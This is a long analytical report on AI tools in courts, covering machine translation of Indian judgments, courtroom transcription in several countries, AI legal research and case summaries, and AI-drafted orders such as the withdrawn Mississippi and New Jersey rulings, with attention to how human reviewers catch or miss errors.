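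The Court released 1,268 translated judgments in January 2023. By December 2024 it had 36,324 judgments in Hindi and 42,765 in 17 other languages, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (2024), an answer to parliament. If the second figure counts each language version separately, the average is about 2,500 judgments per language. The ministry's *Implementation of AI Tools in Judiciary* (2024) gave the same totals two weeks later, so the ministry may not have updated them.

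In an email titled *Seeking willingness from Judicial Officers and Advocates*, Dudeja (2023) told Delhi's district judges on 13 September 2023 that the Chief Justice wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi by 26 November. The High Courts were to form panels of retired and serving judicial officers, trainee judges, retired translators and practising advocates to vet the translations. The district judges had three days to send in the names of volunteers. Advocates with three years' standing at the bar were preferred, but Dudeja mentions no test of their ability to translate.

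If the average judgment had 20 pages and a careful vetter needed ten minutes to compare each page with the English, checking the 36,000 judgments would take 120,000 hours. Meeting the deadline, which was 74 days away, would require about 200 people working eight hours a day without a day off. The real workload depended on the length of the judgments and on how many translations were already finished. Some vetters could be serving trial judges, who would then have less time for their own cases.

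The Supreme Court pays retired judicial officers, translators and advocates Rs 100 per page of the English original to vet AI translations. The government has given it no separate fund for the project. A vetter would earn Rs 100 for a 300-word page, while a translator would earn about Rs 300 at the 2026 rate for translating 300 words of a longer document into English from scratch. The comparison is rough because the vetted translations are from English rather than into it, and the rates come from different years.

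Payment by the page also rewards speed. A vetter who spends 20 minutes comparing a page with the original earns Rs 300 an hour, while one who skims the Hindi in five minutes earns Rs 1,200. The second vetter would catch clumsy phrasing but miss errors that read fluently. Many advocates may work carefully out of professional pride or interest in the project, but the rate gives them no financial reason to do so.

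Committees of judges supervise the work. In November 2024 Abhay Oka, a Supreme Court judge, headed the Supreme Court's committee, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. The committee meets regularly with sub-committees of High Court judges to "expedite the process of translation", in the law ministry's words. The committees also oversee the quality of the translations, according to PIB, the government's press office. Committees like these can appoint vetters and settle disputes over terms, but they can't themselves compare tens of thousands of judgments with the English originals.

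The ministry's answers don't give the number of vetters, the hours they worked or the number of errors they corrected. The Supreme Court apparently hasn't published an error rate for the translations it puts online either. The public therefore knows how many judgments the project has translated but not how well the vetting works.

In September 2026 Justice K.V. Viswanathan recalled reading an AI translation of his first Supreme Court judgment. The judgment began with "leave granted", meaning that the Court had agreed to hear a full appeal, but the Hindi version used *chutti swikriti*, which means "holiday approved", according to Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026). The report doesn't name the tool or mention whether anyone had checked the translation.

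Viswanathan noticed the mistake because he knew the English and could read the Hindi. A litigant who read only Hindi might have been puzzled but unable to work out what the Court meant. Many Supreme Court judgments open with this phrase, so a tool that mistranslates it could repeat the error in thousands of documents. The first vetter to catch such an error can report it so that engineers can fix the software. If vetters only correct the page in front of them, the error will keep coming back and someone will eventually miss it.

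Legal vocabulary makes vetting harder. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that regional languages lacked agreed equivalents for many English legal terms when the Court was developing SUVAS, and that the Bar Council of India has been working on a common list. Without such a list, two competent vetters may correct the same term differently.

This system of part-time vetters may still be reasonable for finished judgments, because it gives many people access to judgments they could not otherwise read, and the English original remains binding. It would be much riskier for trial evidence. Yet a vetter paid by the page would be enough to meet the human verification requirement in the draft national regulations.

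### Transcripts in India and England

India's Supreme Court has used an AI system called TERES since February 2023 to transcribe oral arguments, particularly before its Constitution Benches, the large panels that decide major constitutional questions. *Translation to paperwork*, the exam-preparation site SuperKalam's summary of a press article, describes a system with two layers, in which AI apparently produces a transcript and people then correct it. The Court publishes the transcripts on its website.

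The technology is relatively safe to use in these hearings. The lawyers can check the transcript against their notes, and the Court streams its constitutional hearings, so other people can compare the transcript with what they heard. A misheard sentence in a legal argument also does less damage than one in a witness's evidence, because lawyers normally set out their arguments in writing too.

Adalat AI, a non-profit, makes a transcription tool that trial courts use for witness testimony, judgments and orders. By September 2025, more than 3,000 courts in eight Indian states had adopted it, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The institute also says some courts reported 30% to 50% shorter case timelines. It doesn't explain how they measured this, and shorter timelines would not show that the transcripts were accurate.

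Kerala's lower courts have had to use Adalat AI for witness statements since 1 November 2025. If it fails, judges may use only another platform that the High Court's IT department has vetted, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm*. The restriction protects confidential recordings, but it also makes judges dependent on approved software when Adalat AI is down.

Nirmal writes in *Artificial Intelligence, E-Justice, and Sustaining the Rule of Law*, a case study from a government technology division, that judges need to verify the transcripts, partly because the software may misunderstand regional ways of speaking. A trial judge is well placed to do this because they have just heard the witness and usually know the local language. But reading a transcript as it appears distracts the judge from the witness and the questions. The court could instead read the transcript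 back at the end of the testimony and let the witness and both lawyers object. This takes extra time for every witness, but it lets three more people who heard the testimony check the transcript.

Adalat AI can also translate witness statements. If the record is in English and the witness speaks Malayalam but not English, reading the record back would not help the witness check it. The court would need someone to translate it back into Malayalam or compare it with the recording.

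In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice announced a test of Justice Transcribe, a system the courts agency developed, on Crown Court hearings. If the system proves accurate enough, victims will receive machine-generated transcripts for free instead of paying commercial services hundreds or thousands of pounds, the Law Gazette reported. A victim who attended the hearing might notice a wrong word but would need the recording to prove it.

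### Ireland's recordings and its translation bill

The Irish Courts Service has measured its transcription tool more openly than the Indian courts have theirs. Staff tested the DAR (digital audio recording) AI Assistant on recordings from courthouses across the country, partly to test it on strong accents. The tool made 585 errors in more than 30,000 manually checked words, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). Poor audio caused more trouble than regional accents.

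The service reported a word error rate of 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words is just under 2%. A word error rate counts the words that software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words in a correct transcript. It counts every mistake equally, whether the software leaves out "not" or "um". A low rate is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many errors would change the meaning of someone's evidence.

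Even a low error rate leaves many mistakes in the transcript of a long hearing. Five hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute contain 45,000 words, so an error rate of 2.2% means about 990 mistakes. Someone would have to listen to the whole recording to find them all.

The Courts Service avoids much of this work by using the tool mainly as a search aid. A judge who wants to find what a witness said about a payment can search the transcript, jump to that point and listen to the original. Checking a two-minute exchange this way takes little more than two minutes. The service tells users to check the text against the audio before relying on it, and it doesn't intend the tool to replace outside transcription services. However, the search won't find the passage if the software transcribed the search term incorrectly.

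The service's work on AI translation is less advanced. Murphy (2026) reported in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* that the service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpretation and is considering AI to save money. It was testing a translation tool in July 2026 but said the tool needed "further development and evaluation", according to the Irish Examiner's *'A powerful tool'*. The service had already tested but declined to deploy a staff chatbot, software for anonymising judgments and an assistant for judges because of concerns about their accuracy, completeness or risk.

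Most of the €4 million probably pays for spoken interpretation. The service had spent more than €5 million on interpreters over 18 months, or about €3.3 million a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Courts Service spent more than €5m on interpreters over last 18 months* (2025). Nobody can post-edit spoken interpretation before it takes effect. A witness answers the question as the machine interpreted it, so a mistranslated question can produce a misleading answer even if the answer is translated perfectly. To catch the error during the hearing, the court needs someone in the room who understands both languages, and if it pays an interpreter to do this, it saves little money.

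Courts may also find it hardest to get a bilingual reviewer for the languages in which they most want the software. Irish courts had used interpreters for 70 languages by the time of that 2025 report, including Rohingya, Khmer and Yoruba. A court that can't find a Rohingya interpreter may prefer the software to postponing the case, but it also has nobody to check the output. It could find a reviewer more easily for Polish or Romanian, but it has less need for the software in those languages.

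Low pay may reduce the supply of reviewers. Translators can earn as little as €11 a day if an Irish court postpones a case at short notice, according to The Irish Times' *Translators complain of ‘ridiculous’ pay and conditions while providing services to State* (2026). Qualified people who leave over pay will not be available to check machine translations either. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal technology, describes a critical shortage of qualified court translators and interpreters. A shortage strengthens the case for machine translation but makes it harder for courts to review the results.

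Another Irish state body, the procurement office, has been stricter. When it sought contractors to translate documents into Irish, it barred them from using AI or machine-aided translation for legal texts because the material was complex, Mc Donagh reported in *Government bodies to spend €10.5m hiring external contractors to translate documents*. Polish speakers in an Irish court may need accuracy even more than readers of legislation in Irish, most of whom can also consult the English.

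### Canada's Federal Court

Canada's Federal Court publishes its decisions in English and French. In 2023, it planned to pilot AI translation of those decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Court's public notice on its own use of AI. The Court also promised to consult the relevant people before adopting any use of AI that might affect the public or the legal profession.

Slator's *Canada’s Courts Service Warns Budget Squeeze Leads to Language Cuts* reported that the Court has said the tools assist human translators and do not replace them, and that it has a "control system" to check the accuracy of translations. This assigns the work to translators, which is more specific than a general promise of human oversight. But the phrase "control system" leaves unclear whether they compare every sentence with the original or only a sample.

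The workload is large for a small group of specialists. The Court's chief justice, Paul Crampton, put the number of its precedent-setting rulings at 1,000 to 2,000, according to Law360. He thought machine translation might reduce delays and said the courts' administrative service was asking the government for more translation funding. A tight budget could therefore encourage the Court to use the software while leaving it with too few people to check the output.

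Canadian rulings often quote laws and earlier decisions that already exist in both English and French. The translator should use the existing version, so software needs to find it and identify its source, the head of the federal Translation Bureau told National Magazine. A new translation of a statute could be fluent and faithful to the English but still differ from the official French text, and a reviewer who compared only the judgment and its translation would miss the difference.

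### What is known about post-editing

In commercial work, correcting a machine translation (post-editing) is often faster than translating from scratch, but the time saved varies with the languages, the text and how closely the translator checks it. Those results are a poor guide to courts because a mistranslated word in a confession may take no longer to correct than one in a product manual, but can send someone to prison if the translator misses it.

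The available court figures don't show how much time reviewers save or how many errors they miss. Ireland's word error rate measures the output of its transcription software before anyone reviews it, and India's totals count finished translations. India's Supreme Court named the manual verification of AI translations as a challenge in the Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in the Judicial System* (2025), but the court had not assessed the impact of AI in the courts. At the time, 14 High Courts were using AI to translate judgments.

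A useful test would need to measure both time and accuracy. Suppose a translator needs four hours to translate a witness statement from scratch. Comparing every sentence of a machine translation with the original takes two hours, while reading the translation alone takes 40 minutes. The court could report a saving of 50% with the first method or 83% with the second, but the second skips the comparison that would reveal mistranslations that read fluently.

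Deadlines tempt reviewers to use the shorter method, which also earns them more when they are paid by the page. A researcher could measure the damage by giving translators the same legal document under short and long deadlines, then having other experts count the errors they left in. The courts described here have published no such test of their reviewers.

The University of Surrey is studying AI language tools in legal proceedings, including tools that support interpreters and tools that work alone. Its project, *The Artificial Court Interpreter*, runs until December 2027 and aims to develop ways of evaluating these tools thoroughly.

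## AI legal research and case summaries

A reviewer can check what an AI tool wrote in a research answer or case summary against its sources, but that doesn't reveal what the tool left out. A research tool produces a few paragraphs from a very large database, and a summarising tool reduces a long file to a page or two. Neither output can be compared with its source sentence by sentence, as a machine translation can.

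### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the judge in the builder's case asks whether a homeowner who paid half a bill, by agreement, still owes the rest. A general chatbot may answer from patterns it learned in training, without consulting any document. A court research tool first searches a database of cases and legislation for the passages closest to the question, then passes them to a large language model, which writes an answer with links to the cases. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Grounding answers in legal sources reduces hallucinations and lets users check the answers, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025).

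Some AI tools write an answer and its citations together. Others write the answer first and then look for sources, so they may cite a case that resembles the claim but doesn't support it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, describe a third method, in which the tool selects quotations first and then writes from them. They cite earlier research in which this method produced fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together, and they used it in their own tool for reviewing default judgments.

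A judge can also limit the sources an AI tool uses. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado, gave a tool her district's local rules, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and standing orders. She told it to answer only from a rule, cite the rule every time and say when it didn't know, according to Butler (2026) in *Reimagining justice*, an article from the Thomson Reuters research institute. The judge can check an answer by opening the cited rule. But someone has to replace the documents whenever a rule changes, or the tool will give accurate citations to an outdated version.

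### Where research errors arise

The model can fabricate a case when it writes the answer, by producing a plausible case name that the search never returned. In July 2025 the UK's Upper Tribunal ruled against Marc Gunnarsson, who represented himself in a dispute over coronavirus support payments. ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case* (2025) reports that his draft argument referred to three earlier tribunal decisions. One had a citation number and a short account of the tribunal's reasoning. ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* explains that HMRC, the tax authority, looked for the cases and found that they didn't exist. Gunnarsson accepted that he had used AI to help prepare his submissions.

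Anyone with access to a legal database can do this check in about a minute per case. The reviewer should match both the name and the number, since a fabricated case may have a real case's number.

A misdescription of a real case takes longer to catch than an invented case. The search might return a passage where a court describes a lawyer's argument before rejecting it, and the model might present that argument as the court's ruling. The link would work and the words would match, so a clerk would find the mistake only by reading on to where the court disagreed.

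A search for the closest passages can return a decision that a higher court has since overruled, and reading the whole case won't reveal this. The clerk needs a citator, a database that lists how later courts have treated each decision. Some courts use the AI tool itself for this check. In Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida state circuit, said that his court's tool reports whether a filing rests on good law. If the tool's database is missing the overruling decision, both its research and its check could be wrong.

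The search may also miss a relevant case. A judge who asks about "part payment" may need a case that uses only the legal term "accord and satisfaction", which means settling a debt by agreeing to accept something different. The answer will look complete without that case. A second search may find it, and so may the parties' lawyers, whose written arguments give the judge another list of cases to compare with the tool's. Judges often don't have that help. In roughly three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts, at least one person can't afford a lawyer, according to research that Worledge and colleagues cite.

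Retrieval can also favour one side. Braswell warned that a tool asked for the legal framework in a job discrimination case may draw more on articles from the defence side, because larger firms publish more. Checking the citations would not reveal this bias if every article was real and accurately described. Braswell told Butler's institute that she asks her tools for contrary views.

Suppose an AI tool's research memo cites twelve cases. A clerk might need 12 minutes to confirm that they all exist. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the memo might take ten minutes per case, or two hours. Looking for cases the tool missed could take another hour or a day, because the clerk can't know when the list is complete. A clerk with 15 minutes could truthfully report having checked every citation after confirming only that the cases exist.

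### How often research tools are wrong

The error rate that Wu quoted in 2026 came from a 2024 Stanford University study, which found mistakes in the answers to 17% to 33% of queries to AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools were still more reliable than general chatbots. Both companies said their products had improved significantly since then and link to cases so that users can verify the answers. Their claim of improvement is plausible because the underlying models have changed a great deal in two years. The Stanford range is therefore better treated as a 2024 result than as an estimate for the tools courts use now.

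A 2025 trial had more encouraging results. Researchers led by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI gave 127 law students six legal assignments. They tested a tool that retrieves legal sources and a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. LawNext reported that both substantially improved the students' work on four assignments and saved time on nearly all of them. These gains don't show how often the tools were wrong or how many of their mistakes the students corrected.

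Even a much lower error rate would leave a court with a lot to check. Suppose a clerk asks ten questions for one memo and that errors occur independently. If the tool gets 17% of answers wrong, the memo has an 84% chance of containing at least one wrong answer. At 2%, the chance falls to 18%. At either error rate, the clerk can't tell in advance which answer is wrong and has to check all ten to find it.

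### A 55-page file and a one-page summary

The debt collection files that Worledge and colleagues gathered from the Los Angeles Superior Court averaged about 55 pages. In these cases, a company that has bought an unpaid debt asks the court for a default judgment. The company must have sued within four years of the debtor's last payment.

Suppose such a company sues a cardholder on 10 June 2025. An account statement on page 41 shows that the cardholder last paid on 12 March 2021, so the claim is about three months late and the court should refuse the judgment. The one-page summary leaves out this payment, although it correctly states the balance, the companies that have owned the debt and when the bank wrote the account off as a loss (September 2021).

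A court attorney then checks the summary against the file. Every sentence is true and every link opens the right page, so the attorney finds no errors and approves the summary after ten minutes. The only date it gives from before the lawsuit is September 2021, which makes the claim look as if it was filed on time.

Reading the whole file at a minute a page would reveal the problem, but it would take 55 minutes, so the summary would save no time. The attorney could save time safely by knowing what to look for. An attorney who always checks for the date of the last payment will notice that the summary omits it and can search the statements for it. This works in debt cases because the law specifies the facts that the company must prove.

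It works less well in the builder's case. No checklist would tell a clerk to look for a message in which the homeowner mentions paying half the bill in March. The homeowner can raise the payment at the hearing, but in a default case the defendant hasn't responded, so probably nobody will point out what the summary omitted.

### Learned Hand in California and Michigan

Learned Hand is an AI tool that researches, summarises and drafts for judges. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, founded the company that makes it in 2024. According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), the Los Angeles Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 with six judges and their research attorneys, under a contract worth roughly $314,000. The tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The court planned to use it mainly for civil motions, including requests for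 summary judgment, in which a party asks the judge to decide a case without a trial. These motions can involve hundreds of pages.

In the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), Klapper says that "Deep Verify" checks every sentence of a draft order to make sure the facts match the citations, and that judges can open the sources through links. Even if the process works as he describes, it checks only the sentences in the draft, so it could catch a wrong payment date but not a missing one.

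The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results by late May 2026. The court reviews the tool every quarter and holds it to the same standards as a law clerk or research attorney, including accurate research and sound analysis. Officials did not explain to CalMatters how they measure this. In August, *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin, 2026) called the AI options open to judges unsatisfactory and proposed a secure testing environment under the judiciary's control. Courts could use one to measure a tool's errors themselves instead of relying on the vendor.

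The court has given different accounts of the pilot. In March, officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit the tool's drafts before adopting them as tentative rulings, which suggests that the pilot involved live cases. In May, a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, and that it was months or years away from implementing such a tool. The contract allows both use in live cases and testing on decided motions.

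Motions that have already been decided are a good test of the software, because the court can compare the tool's summary with a ruling that a judge reached without it, and an error harms nobody. They are a weaker test of human review, because attorneys who know that a case is over may check more or less carefully than they would with 20 pending motions.

Samantha Jessner, one of the Los Angeles judges testing the tool, told Wu that she might ask it for the controlling authorities in California on a subject. She can look up each case it lists, but she would need a separate search to find a controlling case that it missed. In Riverside County, seven court attorneys are trying Learned Hand under a $10,000 agreement, mainly to draft research memos for judges. The attorney reviews each memo first, and a judge who trusts the attorney may check it less closely, even though software wrote the first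 version.

The Michigan Supreme Court has used the AI tool Learned Hand since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. An omission could be especially serious here because judges who don't read the application itself may refuse to hear a case if the summary leaves out the applicant's best argument. The applicant would not see the summary, and so might not learn of the omission.

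### Research tools in US federal courts and India

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have contracts to supply AI tools to the US federal courts. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the Northwestern survey, usually begins preparing for a hearing by giving the filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. He told Wu that a law clerk would need 30 minutes to an hour to produce the timeline. Rodriguez also does his own preparation and calls the tool "an extra set of eyes". This can save the clerk's time, and a gap in the timeline does less harm because the judge doesn't depend on it.

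Rodriguez also said that in an age discrimination case, he might upload all the evidence and ask an AI tool to find statements that appear discriminatory. He could quickly check each quotation against the transcript of the witness's testimony. If the tool missed a remark, he would have to find it by reading the transcripts or rely on the employee's lawyer to quote it. Because the lawyer has a strong reason to do so, this use of AI is safer than summarising a file that nobody else will read closely.

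India's Supreme Court has its own research tool, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency (SUPACE), which is meant to find relevant precedents and help judges understand the facts of a case. The Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026) reports that SUPACE was still experimental in February 2026 and not in regular judicial use. A second Indian tool, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA), analyses documents, extracts legal references and organises research material.

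The government describes LegRAA as strictly a research aid that doesn't recommend outcomes, but by organising research, it also influences which cases a judge reads first. The Press Information Bureau gives no accuracy figures for either tool.

### A tribunal judge's disclosed use of summaries

In August 2025 Christopher McNall, a judge in the tax chamber of the UK's First-tier Tribunal, disclosed that he had used AI to help produce a decision. It appeared to be the first published UK decision of its kind, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*. The case involved eleven appeals, with about £15 million in tax at stake, which depended partly on old correspondence with HMRC. McNall partly granted the taxpayers' request for more documents from HMRC.

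In the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge McNall said he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges can access through a private account, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he wrote that the judgment applied in the decision was entirely his own.

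McNall chose a suitable case, an application he could decide on the papers without assessing witnesses. The parties set out their positions in five written submissions, which a judge can read in full, and McNall lists them among the documents he considered. He doesn't say how he checked the summaries or whether he looked for omissions as well as mistakes.

The parties could also do some of the checking, because they had written the submissions, the decision set out their arguments, and McNall had told them about the AI. If he had overlooked an important argument, they could have raised it when asking for permission to appeal. Litigants whose judge doesn't mention using AI may not know to look for this kind of error.

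Senior judges already work with summaries that people prepare. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 UK judges, including five Supreme Court justices. One judge said that an assistant might analyse the cases or prepare a chronology, but that the judge would then go to the cases and the individual documents when writing the judgment. Checking an AI summary against its sources in the same way would catch many errors, but it takes time, which is easier to find in a supreme court than in a busy trial court.

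Some of the judges saw more use for AI in setting out the facts on appeal, a task one of them called "extremely tedious". An appeal judge can compare the tool's account with the trial judge's findings, but a trial judge has no earlier findings to use. A judge who mostly handles trials told Solovey and colleagues that finding the facts should remain a human task. Only one of the 12 participants sat in the County Court, so the study provides little evidence of how judges there would check a summary when they have a full day's list of cases.

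### Highlighting compared with summaries

A tool can mark the passages that seem important in the full text of a file instead of summarising it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches with 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three legal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. The students then judged whether the plaintiff should win and explained why.

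The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups, which received no AI help, a one-sentence summary of each complaint, highlighting in the text, or both the summary and the highlighting. The highlighting came from the model that wrote the summaries, with darker shading for words that had more influence on the summary. All the students could read the full complaint while they answered.

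Students with highlighting alone took an average of 941 seconds, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds for those without AI. Their accuracy didn't suffer, as average scores on the factual questions ranged from 85% to 88% across the four groups. The researchers also found no difference in the length of the students' explanations or in how often they scrolled to the end of a complaint. The summary alone improved neither speed nor accuracy. Students with both kinds of help were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone.

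It isn't clear why highlighting helped. Students who had it did no better on questions whose answers happened to be highlighted, so it doesn't seem to have simply pointed them to the answers.

The experiment tested only single-sentence summaries, which could hardly answer detailed questions about a complaint. A longer summary might have saved time. Two attorneys had both rated 58 of the 100 summaries in the original sample ready to publish, and the researchers used only summaries with that rating, so the results don't show whether students would have noticed a bad one. The students had no time limit, and the tool predates the current generation of language models. Thomson Reuters supplied the tool and employed two of the authors, but the contract guaranteed academic freedom, and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, paid for the study.

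Another, more recent Minnesota trial gives a better picture of AI that condenses legal material. Students who used AI to write a memo from a package of legal sources produced work that was 50% to 70% better, and finished sooner, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They also did better on a later task without AI. But when all the students used AI to revise a second memo, the stronger memos got worse, Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reported. Schwarcz said fatigue and time pressure may have contributed. AI can evidently help people digest legal material, but competent writers may accept changes that make good work worse.

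A smaller study that Nielsen and colleagues describe is closer to the work of a court reviewer. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints, with and without highlighting in the original text. Highlighting cut the average time per complaint from 148 to 83 seconds. The study didn't score the quality of their checks, and the employees said that highlighting made them trust the summaries more, so they may have been faster because they were more efficient or because they were less suspicious.

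These experiments give courts some reason to prefer tools that direct the reviewer to parts of the file over tools that replace it. If a highlighter fails to mark the last payment on page 41, the attorney can still find the date there, but not if they read only a summary that omits it. A summary with links falls in between because it directs the reader to the source of each statement but not to the pages it left out. The advantage of highlighting depends on people reading the unmarked text. In a parallel study by Nielsen's team, students divided their time between the parts of a complaint the same way with or without highlighting, but they had no time limit. An attorney with four minutes for 55 pages might read only the highlighted lines and miss the date.

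## AI-drafted orders and judgments

When a judge signs an order drafted by an AI tool, the tool's words can become the court's. A mistake in a signed order is part of the ruling, whereas a mistake in a summary or research memo affects the case only if the judge relies on it. The risk depends on how closely the judge reads the draft and whether the judge decided the case before seeing it.

### Deciding before or after the draft

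A judge can use a drafting tool in two ways. In decide-first work, the judge studies the case, decides it, and then has the tool write up the reasons. In draft-first work, the tool uses the case file to write a proposed order, including the result, and the judge decides whether to sign it.

Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas federal judge who prepares for hearings with AI timelines, told Wu that he sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling, but only after he has decided and only in areas of law he knows particularly well. Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson in Florida also said that they decide before they ask for a draft. They then edit it much as a judge would edit a template for a routine order.

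Both of Rodriguez's conditions make errors easier to catch. He knows the law, so he can recognise a wrong rule without looking it up, and he has already decided the case, so he can compare the draft with his own conclusion. If he had found that the homeowner owed the builder half the bill, he would immediately notice a draft that ordered payment in full.

Starting from the tool's draft removes that comparison. Suppose the draft in the builder's case begins with whether the homeowner has proved the payment in March, concludes that the evidence is too thin and awards the builder the full amount. A judge who came to the file fresh might have started with a different question, such as why the builder kept no record of payments. A judge who reads the draft first is likely to start from its question and stay close to its answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The judge may also end up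 asking only whether the draft is good enough to sign, and a well-written draft may pass that test even if it favours the wrong side. Signing is also quicker, because a judge who rejects the draft has to write another one.

Deciding first has a weakness too, because writing the reasons helps a judge test the decision. California judges must explain certain rulings in a "statement of decision" if a party asks for one. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), the California Court of Appeal quoted an earlier ruling on the purposes of this statement, which are to show the losing party the grounds for the decision, to let an appeal court see which law the judge applied, and to give the judge a chance to review and correct the intended decision. A judge who can't find good reasons for a result may realise that it is wrong. A large language model can usually write fluent reasons for either side, so a judge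 who leaves the writing to the tool may miss this warning.

A judge who decides before requesting a draft may still have been influenced by AI. If an AI summary left out the homeowner's payment and the judge decided for the builder as a result, comparing the draft with that decision would not reveal the error.

### From the clerk's desk to the appeal court

The intern or law clerk who asks the tool for a draft is usually the first person to read it. This reader knows which passages came from the tool, and may be the only person who does. A second clerk who did not work on the draft can look up every case, but may not suspect that any are invented. The judge heard the parties and knows what he or she decided, so is best placed to spot a wrong result or a misdescribed witness, but is less likely to look up each citation.

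The clerk's office then enters the order on the docket, the court's official record of the case. Staff there can confirm they have the final, signed version, but they don't check its reasoning. Once the order is on the docket, it can bind the parties, so someone may act on it before any correction.

The parties know the facts better than anyone in the court. The losing side also has a strong reason to look up the cases cited against it, although a litigant without a lawyer may not know how. The winning side has little reason to check them. An appeal court can examine the reasons in detail, but it sees only appealed rulings, often a year or more later, and it mostly considers the points the parties raise.

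### The withdrawn rulings in Mississippi and New Jersey

In the two rulings that Senator Grassley asked about in 2025, drafts reached the docket without review in the judges' chambers. Judge Henry Wingate's order of 20 July 2025 temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order by compiling public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check by software, but this early draft went onto the docket without that review. The defendants pointed out its errors in an unopposed motion, and a corrected order replaced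 it on 23 July.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals was handling an investor lawsuit against the company CorMedix. A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, according to Neals (2025). Both the judge's chambers and the law school prohibited such use of ChatGPT, but Neals had told his staff about the ban only verbally. Here too, an early draft went onto the docket before review and cite-checking. It stayed there from 30 June until after 22 July, when the defendants' lawyers wrote to the judge. According to Grassley (2025), the lawyers said that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, quoted words that did not appear in the cited decisions, and got the outcomes of cited cases wrong.

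Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight", and Neals called it human error. Neither blamed haste, though Wingate mentioned his very busy docket in closing. In each case, someone apparently trusted the tool's output enough to put it in a draft, which then did not go through the review that might have caught the errors. Both chambers had a review procedure, but apparently nothing stopped a draft from reaching the docket without it.

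These are the judges' own accounts, written in response to a senator's questions. Some of the main sentences in their letters are nearly identical, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed", so the letters were probably based on a common text. Neither judge said who docketed the draft or whether he had read it himself. Because neither draft went through the review, the incidents don't show whether the review would have found the errors.

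Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. The printouts should stop nearly all invented cases, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. They won't reveal a false account of what a party alleged, which Wu lists among the errors in the two rulings. The second clerk has to reread the complaint to find that kind of error.

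Judge Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review process. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors said courts had more to gain from embracing the technology. A ban is also hard to define. Neals noted that common research tools now contain unavoidable AI, and the cite-checking software in both chambers uses it. An intern who ignored a spoken ban might also ignore a written one, and would have a good reason to hide the AI use from the next person to read the draft.

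Both judges removed their flawed rulings from public view so that nobody would cite them. Grassley wanted the rulings back on the docket to preserve the history of the cases. Removing a ruling protects litigants who might rely on it but makes it harder for others to study what went wrong. Wingate's original remains in the public record only as an exhibit attached to a motion.

### Invented cases in two California orders

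A court can also sign an order containing an AI error that originated outside the court. The California Court of Appeal described one such error in *Campos & Munoz* (March 2026), an opinion reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog that lived with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Munoz's declaration relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, a supposed California Supreme Court decision she had found in a Reddit article. Her lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, cited it in a letter to the other side along with a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden*, but neither case existed as cited.

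A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, ruled for Munoz after a hearing in September 2024. The commissioner told Torres's lawyer to write up the order, although Torres had lost. The lawyer's draft cited both invented cases against her own client, and the commissioner approved it because it matched the oral ruling.

As in other decide-first work, the commissioner made the decision before the order was drafted, but here a lawyer wrote the draft instead of a tool. The commissioner could compare the order with the decision, and the two agreed. But that comparison could not reveal that the cases cited in the order were fictitious, and nobody looked them up.

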